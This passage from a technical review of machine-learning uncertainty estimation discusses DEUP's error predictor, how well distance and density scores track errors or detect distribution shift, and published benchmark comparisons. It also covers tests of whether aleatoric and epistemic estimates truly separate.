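Suppose the main network predicts 0.7 at some input, and four repeated measurements there give 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. The squared errors average 0.115. The sample variance of the four labels, about 0.033, estimates the noise. Subtracting it from the average squared error leaves 0.082, close to the true excess risk of 0.09 if the true mean is 1.0. A distance score couldn't have produced this estimate, because the estimate depends on where the labels fell relative to the prediction.

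However, the excess risk of one network isn't the same as its bias. In the four-network example, the network that predicted 0.6 had an excess risk of 0.16, while the squared bias was 0.1225. The rest came from the difference between that network's prediction and the average prediction. DEUP therefore includes bias in its estimate without separating it from data and procedural uncertainty.

Lahlou and colleagues describe three cases for estimating the noise $a(x)$. If the labels are known to be noiseless, $a(x)$ is zero. If the experiment can be repeated at the same input, the variation between repetitions gives the noise. Otherwise they set $a(x)$ to zero and treat the result as a cautious upper bound, which is good enough for ranking inputs if the noise is similar everywhere.

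Many networks already have a variance head, but using it for $a(x)$ would hide the model's bias. In the case above, the variance head and the error predictor would both learn 0.13, so their difference would be zero. Estimating $a(x)$ from repeated measurements avoids this because it compares labels with one another and doesn't use the network's predictions.

### Where distance comes back in

Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP largely for settings where a model is used to select its own training examples. Each new example changes the main network, so an error recorded earlier may no longer apply. They therefore give the error predictor extra inputs describing the current training set: the logarithm of the training density at $x$, the logarithm of a model variance from an ensemble or a Gaussian process, and a marker for whether $x$ is in the training set.

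With the density as an input, the error predictor converts a distance score into an expected error, as the curve described earlier does. It learns this conversion from held-out errors and can combine the density with its other inputs.

These additions also reduce the need for a separate held-out set. One can train the main network on part of the data, record its errors on the rest and then swap the parts. For CIFAR-10, Lahlou and colleagues repeatedly trained on eight of the ten classes and used the other two as unfamiliar examples, then trained the final network on all ten. They tested it on images of house numbers and measured the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty and the network's loss. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the images by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by loss.

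| Method | Rank correlation with loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the losses more accurately than the ensemble but was no better at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. With a larger network, the rank correlations were 0.465 for DEUP and 0.401 for the ensemble. House numbers have no correct label among the ten classes, so Lahlou and colleagues calculated the loss as if the right answer were "none of them". The "error" here therefore measures how strongly the network assigns an unfamiliar image to some class, not a systematic error about a relation it was supposed to learn.

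Their ablations, which removed some of the error predictor's inputs, reveal more about bias.

| Inputs to the error predictor | Rank correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Density, variance and training-set marker | 0.426 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 |
| Density and marker | 0.403 |
| Variance and marker | 0.401 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 |
| Image alone | 0.352 |

When used directly as scores, the variance reached 0.378 and the log density 0.305, so learning from errors improved on both. But the best version of DEUP didn't receive the image, and adding it made the results worse. An error predictor that receives only density, variance and the marker must give the same estimate to any two new images with the same density and variance. If the network is biased on one and correct on the other, the estimate will reflect their average error. The version that worked best on images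 therefore couldn't locate bias among equally familiar inputs.

The same limitation applies to two other experiments. In one, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the error predictor received only the log density. The agent learned faster than three alternatives. In the other, DEUP had to find the highest point of a function of ten variables, and the error predictor received only the variance of a Gaussian process. DEUP consistently found the highest point, while the usual method, which used the same kind of variance without correcting it, got stuck at lower peaks. The second result shows that learning from errors can repair a badly scaled variance, but it doesn't show that DEUP can find bias where the variance is low.

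The drug experiment is better evidence. Lahlou and colleagues trained networks on 1,385 pairs of cancer drugs to predict how well each pair works together, and here the error predictor did receive the drugs' own features. DEUP's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the size of the network's errors, compared with 0.30 for an ensemble, 0.14 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.12 for DUE. Intervals meant to contain 68% of the true values contained 36% for DEUP and between 11% and 15% for the others, so DEUP's were less overconfident but still much too narrow. However, the ensemble had only three members. Lahlou and colleagues also did not subtract noise from DEUP's estimate, so some of its advantage may have come from predicting which drug pairs had noisy measurements.

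### What the error predictor can't learn

DEUP needs many labels because a squared error is a noisy measurement of excess risk. With a prediction of 0.7, a true mean of 1.0 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.04, the squared error has a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. Estimating that mean to within 10% takes about 100 held-out labels near the input. Rotating which part of the data is held out avoids setting those labels aside permanently, but the recorded errors then come from networks trained on less data than the final one.

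Errors in the two estimates also carry over into their difference. When Lahlou and colleagues added noise to a one-dimensional example, DEUP needed more held-out data and still produced some negative uncertainties, although excess risk cannot be negative. They suggest clipping such values. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026), which adapts DEUP to rank stocks, does this by setting the estimate to zero whenever the predicted error is below the noise floor. But if the true excess risk is zero and the estimate has Gaussian error with standard deviation $s$, the clipped estimate averages $0.4s$, so correct predictions will appear somewhat uncertain.

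Like any curve fitted to held-out errors, the error predictor has to extrapolate beyond its labels. Suppose that held-out squared errors average 0.1 at a distance of 1 from the training data and 0.2 at a distance of 2, and that there are no labels farther out. A straight line and a decision tree can both fit these averages exactly. At a distance of 10, however, the line predicts an error of 1.0, while the tree predicts 0.2 because it repeats the last value it learned.

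Learning from past labels doesn't help with later concept shift either, because no score computed from a single input can detect it. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves that pooling a fixed error predictor's outputs over many inputs doesn't help as long as the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same. Pooling the scores of 10,000 images detected corrupted CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. On stocks, pooled scores were also near chance at identifying days when the model ranked badly (about 0.55), while an index based on the model's recent realised results scored 0.72. The stock results come from historical simulation on at most 100 companies, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

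Wizgall and colleagues object to DEUP's target, the excess risk. Suppose the data leave two values of the true mean equally plausible at some input, 0.8 and 1.2, and the network predicts 1.2. If the true mean is 1.2, the excess risk is zero, even though the learner could not have known it was right. Wizgall and colleagues instead average the excess risk over all the values the data leave plausible, which here gives half of $0.4^2$, or 0.08. This is the sum of the variance of the plausible values, 0.04, and the squared distance of the prediction from their mean, also 0.04. The second term still increases when the model fits badly, so this definition keeps the advantage of excess risk over variance alone.

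They then compared 17 methods on 13 tables of real inputs with artificial labels, for which they could calculate this quantity. DEUP was one of the two worst at ranking inputs by it, and a version of SNGP, which is built on distance, was one of the two best. Every method, including DEUP, also agreed only weakly with the excess risk relative to the true function, which DEUP tries to predict. All the methods followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than the version with the model's own error added, so SNGP's high ranking doesn't mean that it detects bias. A more likely explanation is that much of the uncertainty in these tasks came from limited data, which distance tracks well, while DEUP had to learn its target from noisy squared errors.

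## How reliable are distance scores when the data change?

A distance score can be good at separating changed inputs from familiar ones and still be poor at identifying which of the network's predictions are wrong. Papers on distance scores mostly report the first ability, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is easier to test because it needs no labels for the changed inputs and doesn't depend on the predictions. Someone deciding which predictions to trust needs *error tracking*, meaning that the score is higher where the network is wrong.

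### Telling changed inputs from wrong predictions

Suppose a network classifies four ordinary photographs, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the training data, and four blurred ones, at distances 5, 6, 7 and 8. It misclassifies only the ordinary one at distance 3 and the blurred one at distance 6. Every blurred photograph is farther away than every ordinary one, so the AUROC for detecting blur is 1.

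We measure error tracking the same way, but compare wrong and right predictions instead of unfamiliar and familiar inputs. Two wrong and six right predictions make 12 pairs, and the wrong prediction has the larger distance in 6 of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, no better than guessing. The blur changed the features but didn't make the network less accurate.

A score can also track errors perfectly but fail to detect blur. For example, a score of 1 for the two wrong predictions and 0 for the other six would have an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting blur, counting ties as half.

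Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, used a second measure of error tracking, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). They sort the $N$ predictions from most to least certain and compute $F(q)$, the accuracy of the most certain share $q$. Then

$$A=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F(i/N)}{F(1)}-1,\qquad \mathrm{rAULC}=\frac{A}{A_{\text{best}}},$$

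where $A_{\text{best}}$ is the value for a perfect ordering. A random ordering gives about 0, a perfect one gives 1, and a negative value means that the network was more often right where the score was high. If three of four predictions are right and the wrong one is the third most certain, the accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75. This gives $A\approx0.14$, compared with 0.25 for the perfect ordering, so the rAULC is 0.56.

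Postels and colleagues call this property calibration. The word usually means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but most of the methods they tested don't output probabilities, so they could only check the ordering.

### Corrupted images and driving scenes

Each method was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested on versions of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. Of the methods tested, DUQ, SNGP and DDU constrain distances in feature space. MIR (which reconstructs the input), DCU (which uses contrastive training) and the Posterior Network try to retain information in other ways. The baselines were an ordinary network's softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble.

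The table also gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, where Postels and colleagues report it.

| Method | House numbers, detection AUROC | CIFAR-10 errors, AUROC | CIFAR-10 errors, rAULC | CIFAR-100 errors, AUROC | CIFAR-100 errors, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | – | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
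| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 0.843 | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 0.916 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| Posterior Network | – | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |

DCU detected house numbers almost perfectly, but on corrupted images it tracked errors much less well than dropout did. Dropout ranked only fifth of the seven methods at detection. Of the six single-network methods, only SNGP beat softmax entropy on all four error measures. Postels and colleagues point out that it is also the only one of the six that takes its uncertainty from the distribution of its predictions. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100 because its class centroids became too noisy.

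A score can get a high AUROC here merely by detecting corruption, because each AUROC pools clean images with images at all five levels of severity. Suppose that half the images are clean, with 95% accuracy, and half are badly corrupted, with 50% accuracy. A score that only distinguished the two halves would have an AUROC of about 0.78 for predicting errors.

The second set of tests used semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. One dataset consisted of Cityscapes street scenes with the same kinds of corruption, and the other came from the driving simulator CARLA. For CARLA, the networks trained on scenes with the sun overhead and were tested on scenes that became gradually rainier or gradually darker, until the sun was 5° below the horizon.

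| Method | Cityscapes AUROC | Cityscapes rAULC | CARLA AUROC | CARLA rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

On the CARLA driving scenes, DDU did worse than guessing. SNGP was slightly behind softmax entropy on both measures, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat it. Dropout was also behind softmax entropy, and the ensemble was ahead on only one measure. So the methods that need more computation had a clear advantage on artificial corruptions but almost none on this more realistic shift.

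DDU's results may be partly due to the implementation. The version tested here scored 0.663 on house numbers, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues reported 0.979 for theirs. They also intended density to be used with softmax entropy, but this test used density alone to detect errors. DUQ was at a disadvantage too, because Postels and colleagues chose the strength of each method's constraint by its loss on familiar validation data, which set the weight of DUQ's gradient penalty to zero on CIFAR-10. In the original test of DUQ on house numbers, that penalty had raised DUQ's score above an ordinary classifier's.

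If these methods work because they preserve distance, a stronger constraint should improve them, at least up to a point. To test this, Postels and colleagues trained four methods on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths, then tested them on digits rotated by up to 180°. The rank correlation between constraint strength and error tracking (rAULC) was 0.96 for MIR, which doesn't constrain distances. For DUQ it was −0.83, so a stronger penalty went with worse error tracking. The values for SNGP (0.61) and DDU (−0.43) are hard to interpret because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint in both methods, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it correlated rAULC with the setting or the strength. The constraints also had no reliable effect on OOD detection. Postels and colleagues suspect the cause is the reliance on Euclidean distance between images.

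Density in feature space tracks errors poorly. One explanation is that a feature vector's position contains some information about whether the prediction is right, but also much irrelevant information. The single-network methods save time. SNGP took 0.44 milliseconds to classify an image, compared with 5.17 for dropout with ten passes and 0.36 for an ordinary network.

### Later comparisons with plain confidence

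Detection scores have improved since 2022, for instance through the rescaling of feature vectors that Müller and Hein introduced, but a score that detects unusual inputs can still fail to identify the model's errors. In Mucsányi and colleagues' 2024 ImageNet comparison, described in the previous section, a Mahalanobis score recognised corrupted photographs but not misclassified clean ones.

On familiar inputs, an ordinary network's highest class probability is a strong baseline. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores across several causes of failure and found this baseline the best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced method consistently beat it across medical datasets, and that better OOD detection didn't necessarily improve error detection on familiar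 images.

A likely reason is that many errors on familiar inputs occur near the boundary between two classes, where the network is less confident but training data may be plentiful.

Adding distance to confidence doesn't always help either. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and compared its highest class probability, its entropy, the distance to the predicted class's mean, and two combinations of these. The scores based on confidence ranked errors best. With 250 labelled images for choosing a threshold, Gogulapati could not guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions using either distance alone or all three signals combined.

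Gogulapati's test is demanding because it corrects for trying 315 candidate rules. Even a rule with no errors has to accept at least 171 of the 250 images before the guarantee holds. A score will fail if it ranks a few mistakes among its most trusted predictions. The study used one training run and no changed images, so it doesn't measure what distance adds under distribution shift.

Recent literature treats detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and detecting misclassifications as separate tasks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes Mahalanobis distance and single-network methods like DUQ as aimed more at the first than the second. Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection but call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty. Averly (2023), in *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*,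 instead redefines the detection task, arguing that a detector should reject the inputs on which the model can't perform well, whether they come from a new class or show a known class in a new style.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and far away

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these scores cannot, in principle, even do out-of-distribution detection. The task is to tell whether an input came from a different distribution. Methods based on class probabilities measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and methods based on features measure whether the input's features are unusual. Li and colleagues say that no adjustment of the scores can fix this mismatch, because training only on familiar classes does not require a classifier to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

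Their simplest demonstration used a network that classified images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features almost coincided, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. This is another case of feature collapse, but with natural images and an ordinary training task.

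Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error in ImageNet networks comes from such overlap. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, so its training data included examples of what it had to detect. It still made errors on the harder datasets. With the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, more than 5% error remained on unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet's.

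Their claim that this error is irreducible for any method that uses the features is too strong. Suppose that familiar inputs have a single feature between −1 and 1, while half the unfamiliar ones are at −3 and half at 3. A linear classifier can only rank inputs by position along the line, so its AUROC is 0.5, but distance from zero separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. The oracle shows how hard the problem is for linear methods, but it doesn't limit how well other methods can do.

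The evidence about irrelevant features is stronger. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the few dozen or few hundred directions that worked best for detecting a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, so the features already contained information that the full score was not using well. But choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen to detect one set made detection worse on others, such as textures and photographs of plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to solve the same problem using only training data, gave little or no improvement except on ordinary residual networks.

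Class probabilities have different weaknesses. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so networks label them with low confidence even though the images resemble the training data. Class probabilities distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also labelled pictures of stripes, which belong to no ImageNet class, as confidently as familiar images.

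Li and colleagues reported similar failures in text. They tested several scores based on the class probabilities of BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the scores also accepted over 95% of the pairs from one new dataset, SNLI, and over 92% from another, QNLI. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so a user would want to accept BART's answers there if they are mostly right. Only testing whether the scores track BART's errors could show whether they failed.

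Li and colleagues combined features and probabilities by adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to the highest class probability. This improved the detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on two other sets of images. Training with unfamiliar examples made a CIFAR-10 network better at detecting most new classes, but lowered its accuracy by over 10% on shifted images that it should still have classified correctly.

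They also object to using epistemic uncertainty for detection. As training data accumulate, a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its weights shrinks towards zero, but unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In their experiment, a Bayesian output layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. That layer had a fixed number of weights, so it had the weakness that van Amersfoort and colleagues criticised in SNGP's random features. The objection applies less to a Gaussian process whose kernel decays with distance, because its uncertainty stays high far from the data.

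Knowing the exact density of the training data wouldn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues show this with familiar inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by the true familiar density is the same as ranking them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them by $x$ gives 0.92, and a badly wrong model with its mean far to the left of 0 produces this better ranking.

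But if the unfamiliar inputs had mean −2 instead, ranking by $x$ would give an AUROC of 0.08, while the true density would still give 0.86. A score can beat the density here only if we know which side the unfamiliar inputs will appear on. This supports the main point that detection depends on the ratio of two densities, one of which is unknown. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend likelihood ratios as the principled approach.

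In the closest thing to a published reply, *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) mostly agrees with Li and colleagues, calling their argument complementary to a more mundane finding about benchmarks. A detector for unfamiliar documents had scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, but the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911, and the AUROC of a plain Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

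A gap like the one Li and colleagues describe remained after that fault was corrected. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar class could recognise it with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to familiar data alone closed the gap. But the corrected memo result shows that distance can work well on a new class. Li and colleagues establish that this is not guaranteed, but they do not show that it is rare.

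One practical recommendation is to decide first whether a shift needs to be detected. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a network that gives correct results on the new images to one that flags them all. Good training makes a network insensitive to harmless differences, so its outputs contain less information for detecting the shift.

### When only the labels change

No score computed from the input alone can detect concept shift. Suppose a network recommends treatment for lesions wider than 10 mm, as the medical guideline requires, and gets all of 1,000 scans right. The guideline then changes to 8 mm. The network is now wrong on 150 scans with lesions between 8 and 10 mm wide, so its accuracy on the same 1,000 scans falls from 100% to 85%. The distances don't change, so the AUROC for telling the scans before the change from the scans after it is 0.5. Distance also won't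 single out the 150 errors if lesions of that width were common in the training data.

The network's confidence might do better in this case, because the affected lesions happen to lie close to the old cut-off, where the network is less sure. If the new guideline instead exempted patients with a certain illness, regardless of lesion width, confidence would not have this advantage. New labels would reveal either change quickly. Among 100 newly labelled scans, we would expect about 15 errors, compared with none before the change.

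In Postels and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits, a 6 turned by 180° looks like a 9 but is still labelled 6. The network will probably call it a 9, and the better it recognises the shape as a 9, the more similar the image will seem to the training data.

Distance scores can also raise false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which deals with harmful shifts in models for tabular data, includes a test that compares the features of new inputs with those of a labelled reference batch, one dimension at a time. It describes this test as sensitive to shifts that may never affect the labels. When inputs and labels change together, as they often do in practice, distance can give a useful warning. How useful it is depends on how closely the two changes are linked, which cannot be inferred from the scores.

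### Rankings that don't carry over

Even for detection alone, which score works best depends on the data. *MahaVar* (2026) compares nearest-neighbour distance with two versions of the Mahalanobis score. The table gives the average AUROC over several sets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 83.8% | 91.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| Mahalanobis with rescaled features | 87.9% | 90.8% |

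The Mahalanobis score beat nearest neighbours by 3.3 percentage points on ImageNet but trailed by 3.7 on CIFAR-10. Müller and Hein found that rescaled Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on all 44 ImageNet networks, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that this finding doesn't extend to that smaller dataset.

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found much larger reversals with vision-language models, which classify an image by how well it matches the name of each class. They tested seven detectors on 17 familiar datasets. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, each detector accepted more than 80% of unfamiliar ones on at least one dataset. In a separate comparison of three models, changing only the model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 tests.

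Their explanation is that the detectors rely on different signals, *level* and *sharpness*. Level is how well the image matches its best class name. Sharpness is how far that match exceeds the average over all the names. An image with a best match of 0.30 and an average of 0.20 has the same sharpness as one with a best match of 0.20 and an average of 0.10, but a higher level.

Detectors based on sharpness worked better than those based on level on ImageNet. But on a dataset of bird species, a sharpness detector accepted 23% of unfamiliar images, while a level detector accepted 2%. The Mahalanobis score, which De la Jara and colleagues group with the level detectors, did well when the familiar images formed compact clusters and badly on ImageNet, where the images vary widely.

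They then combined the signals by converting each image's original detector score, level and sharpness into percentiles among familiar images and keeping the lowest of the three. An image therefore has to look ordinary on every signal to be accepted. This lowered the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 38.1% to 28.8% for one detector and from 42.6% to 30.5% for another. Neither detector used a distance score, but the result suggests that combining signals can help when they fail on different inputs.

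Results are similar on larger benchmarks. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) covers 140 sets of unfamiliar images and finds that no method is best on all of them. Methods that did well on images similar to the training data often fell behind on very different ones, and vice versa. The paper's own method stayed near the top, but its designers ran the comparison. *ICONIC-444* (2026) is a benchmark of 3.1 million images with uniform backgrounds. Scores that use inner layers, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, had consistently low false-positive rates on it, though results varied with the number of classes and the type of network.

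A distance score can also detect some kinds of change well and fail on others. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on altered recordings of brain activity. Mahalanobis distance beat the scores based on the network's predictions when the alteration was resampling, shuffling the channels or changing the reference electrode. But Mahalanobis distance did consistently worse than guessing when a filter removed the slow components of the signal, because it tended to place the altered recordings closer to the training data than the originals. This is possibly because filtering leaves less variation in the signal. Earlier Mahalanobis scores had missed black images, which also lack variation.

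The rankings of competing methods are no more stable when training data are scarce. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, on five regression datasets. They drew 50 random training sets of each size from 30 to 500 examples and scored the predictive distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. They did not test any distance scores or distribution shift.

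On synthetic data, the estimated probability that dropout is truly better than an ensemble was 1% with 30 training examples and practically 100% with 50. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, it was practically 100% with 50 examples and 2% with 200.

Many papers compare methods on a single training set, which can easily rank them in the wrong order when their scores are close. With 50 synthetic examples, dropout scored 0.192 on average and the ensemble 0.206, but the standard deviations between training sets were 0.015 and 0.017. If the two scores varied independently, a comparison on one training set would wrongly favour the ensemble about a quarter of the time. Both methods trained on the same samples, so the true rate may be lower.

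## Do separated uncertainty estimates match known answers?

Researchers can check a prediction against its label, but the label doesn't show how noisy it is or how much the model still had to learn about the input. They therefore usually judge aleatoric and epistemic estimates by how useful those estimates are for a task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which examples to label next.

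The trouble with this approach is that the best estimate changes with the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, compared several ways to calculate epistemic uncertainty from a second-order distribution. Mutual information worked best for OOD detection. For active learning, the best measure was the gain in accuracy that the learner would expect from finding out the true class probabilities. The two measures can rank the same inputs in opposite orders:

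| Two networks' probabilities for the first class | Mutual information | Expected gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.091 bits | 0 |
| 0.45 and 0.6 | 0.016 bits | 0.05 |

In the top row, both networks give the first class the higher probability, so finding out which network is right would not change the decision. In the bottom row, the average of 0.525 also makes the first class the better choice. But if the true probability is 0.45, choosing the second class would be right 55% of the time instead of 45%. Each measure suits a different decision, so success at one task doesn't show that an estimate measures epistemic uncertainty correctly.

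Wizgall and colleagues found a similar problem in their wine test. They ranked their methods twice, by how well each detected red wines and by how well its epistemic estimates agreed with known values on other tasks. They compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0.5 if they are unrelated. W was 0.89 when the test used all the red wines, but only 0.49 to 0.64 when the red and white wines were equally far from the training data.

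A deep ensemble detected the matched red wines best, with an AUROC of 0.67. The two methods that agreed best with the known values scored only 0.53 and 0.55. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.95, so the matched wines differed in ways a model could learn.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test needs a known value for at least one source of uncertainty. A researcher can choose the noise in an artificial dataset, or estimate it by asking many people to label the same input. If the researcher also chooses the distribution that the true function comes from, Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior. Alternatively, the researcher can intervene, for example by adding training data, and see which estimate changes.

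It isn't enough for each estimate to agree with its own target. Suppose that a method reports the total uncertainty twice, once as its aleatoric estimate and once as its epistemic estimate:

| Input | True noise | True epistemic uncertainty | Reported for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The reported values have a rank correlation of 0.95 with each of the true columns, even though the method separates nothing. Detecting this requires comparing the correlation between the two estimates (1.0) with the correlation between the true values (0.8). Wizgall and colleagues call the difference, here 0.2, *excess entanglement*.

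Few interventions affect only one source of uncertainty, so their results also need careful interpretation. If a model predicts the average of $n$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the uncertainty from limited data is the variance of that average, $\sigma^2/n$. Collecting more labels reduces this uncertainty without changing the noise variance, but doubling the noise variance doubles both. An epistemic estimate that rises with label noise may therefore be correct.

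### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues tested separation on real images, in the same comparison that produced the earlier results on misclassified photographs. They reimplemented 19 methods, trained them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and evaluated them on 13 tasks. For the 12 methods that produce a second-order distribution, they split the uncertainty into expected entropy and mutual information.

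On ImageNet, the rank correlation between these two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A different way of splitting the uncertainty also gave high correlations, and artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the data did not lower them much.

Some of this correlation is genuine, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, which leaves networks with less data about ambiguous images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that the unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45, based on the correlation between the models' epistemic estimates and the disagreement among human annotators. This figure relies on the same kind of epistemic estimates that they question, and random errors in either quantity would make it too low. Even so, the gap between 0.45 and 0.78 is large.

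Part of the excess may come from the arithmetic of class probabilities. Suppose that the raw outputs of two networks differ by 1, first near the boundary between two classes and then far from it:

| Raw outputs | Probabilities of first class | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.96 bits | 0.044 bits |
| 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.971 and 0.989 | 0.14 bits | 0.003 bits |

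The raw outputs are equally far apart in both rows, but both estimates are much lower in the second row because the probabilities are close to 1. Inputs that range from easy to hard will therefore tend to produce correlated estimates, even if the networks' raw outputs are equally far apart for all of them.

To test the aleatoric estimates separately, Mucsányi and colleagues compared them with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. Almost all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this disagreement. The highest possible correlation is unknown but below 1, because many images tie on measured disagreement and a few annotators per image give only a rough estimate of the noise. For example, if five people label an image and each independently chooses the first of two classes with probability 0.9, all five will agree 59% of the time. The measured entropy will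 then be zero, although the true entropy is 0.47 bits.

Distance methods came both first and last in the epistemic test, which was to detect artificially corrupted photographs. The Mahalanobis score came first, but its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level more severe than the level used to tune it. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. DUQ was tested only on CIFAR-10 because it had memory and stability problems on ImageNet.

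The Mahalanobis score was also the only one that did not correlate with human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as a strength, because an epistemic score should not respond to noise. When they paired it with an ordinary network's uncertainty, the two had a rank correlation of only 0.15. They call this pairing a promising way to obtain separate estimates. DDU had already combined density with entropy in much the same way.

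A low correlation is weak evidence of separation, however, because random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with the network's uncertainty. The evidence that the Mahalanobis score is epistemic is that it detects corrupted images. But corruption can also make an image more ambiguous, so even a perfect detector of corruption would not necessarily measure epistemic uncertainty.

The results also depend on how the study chose its scores. For each second-order method, the researchers tried up to 14 ways of turning the distribution into one number and reported the best for each task. Scored this way, a shallow ensemble, which puts several output layers on one shared network, was the best second-order method at detecting corruption. It did no better than an ordinary network when scored with the epistemic estimate from the entropy split.

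### Tasks with a known posterior

Wizgall and colleagues created their own labels so that they could calculate the right answers. They kept the real inputs from 13 tables of data, on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and bicycle hire, with between 4 and 21 variables. Each task then required four steps:

1. Draw a true function at random from a chosen prior.
2. Calculate its values at the training inputs and add noise of known variance.
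3. Train the method on these inputs and noisy labels only.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to the same prior and labels, and draw 1,000 functions from the resulting posterior.

The true function was drawn from the prior used in the last step, so the posterior is correct unless the calculation contains an error. To catch such an error, the researchers checked that the posterior's 90% intervals contained the true function 90% of the time.

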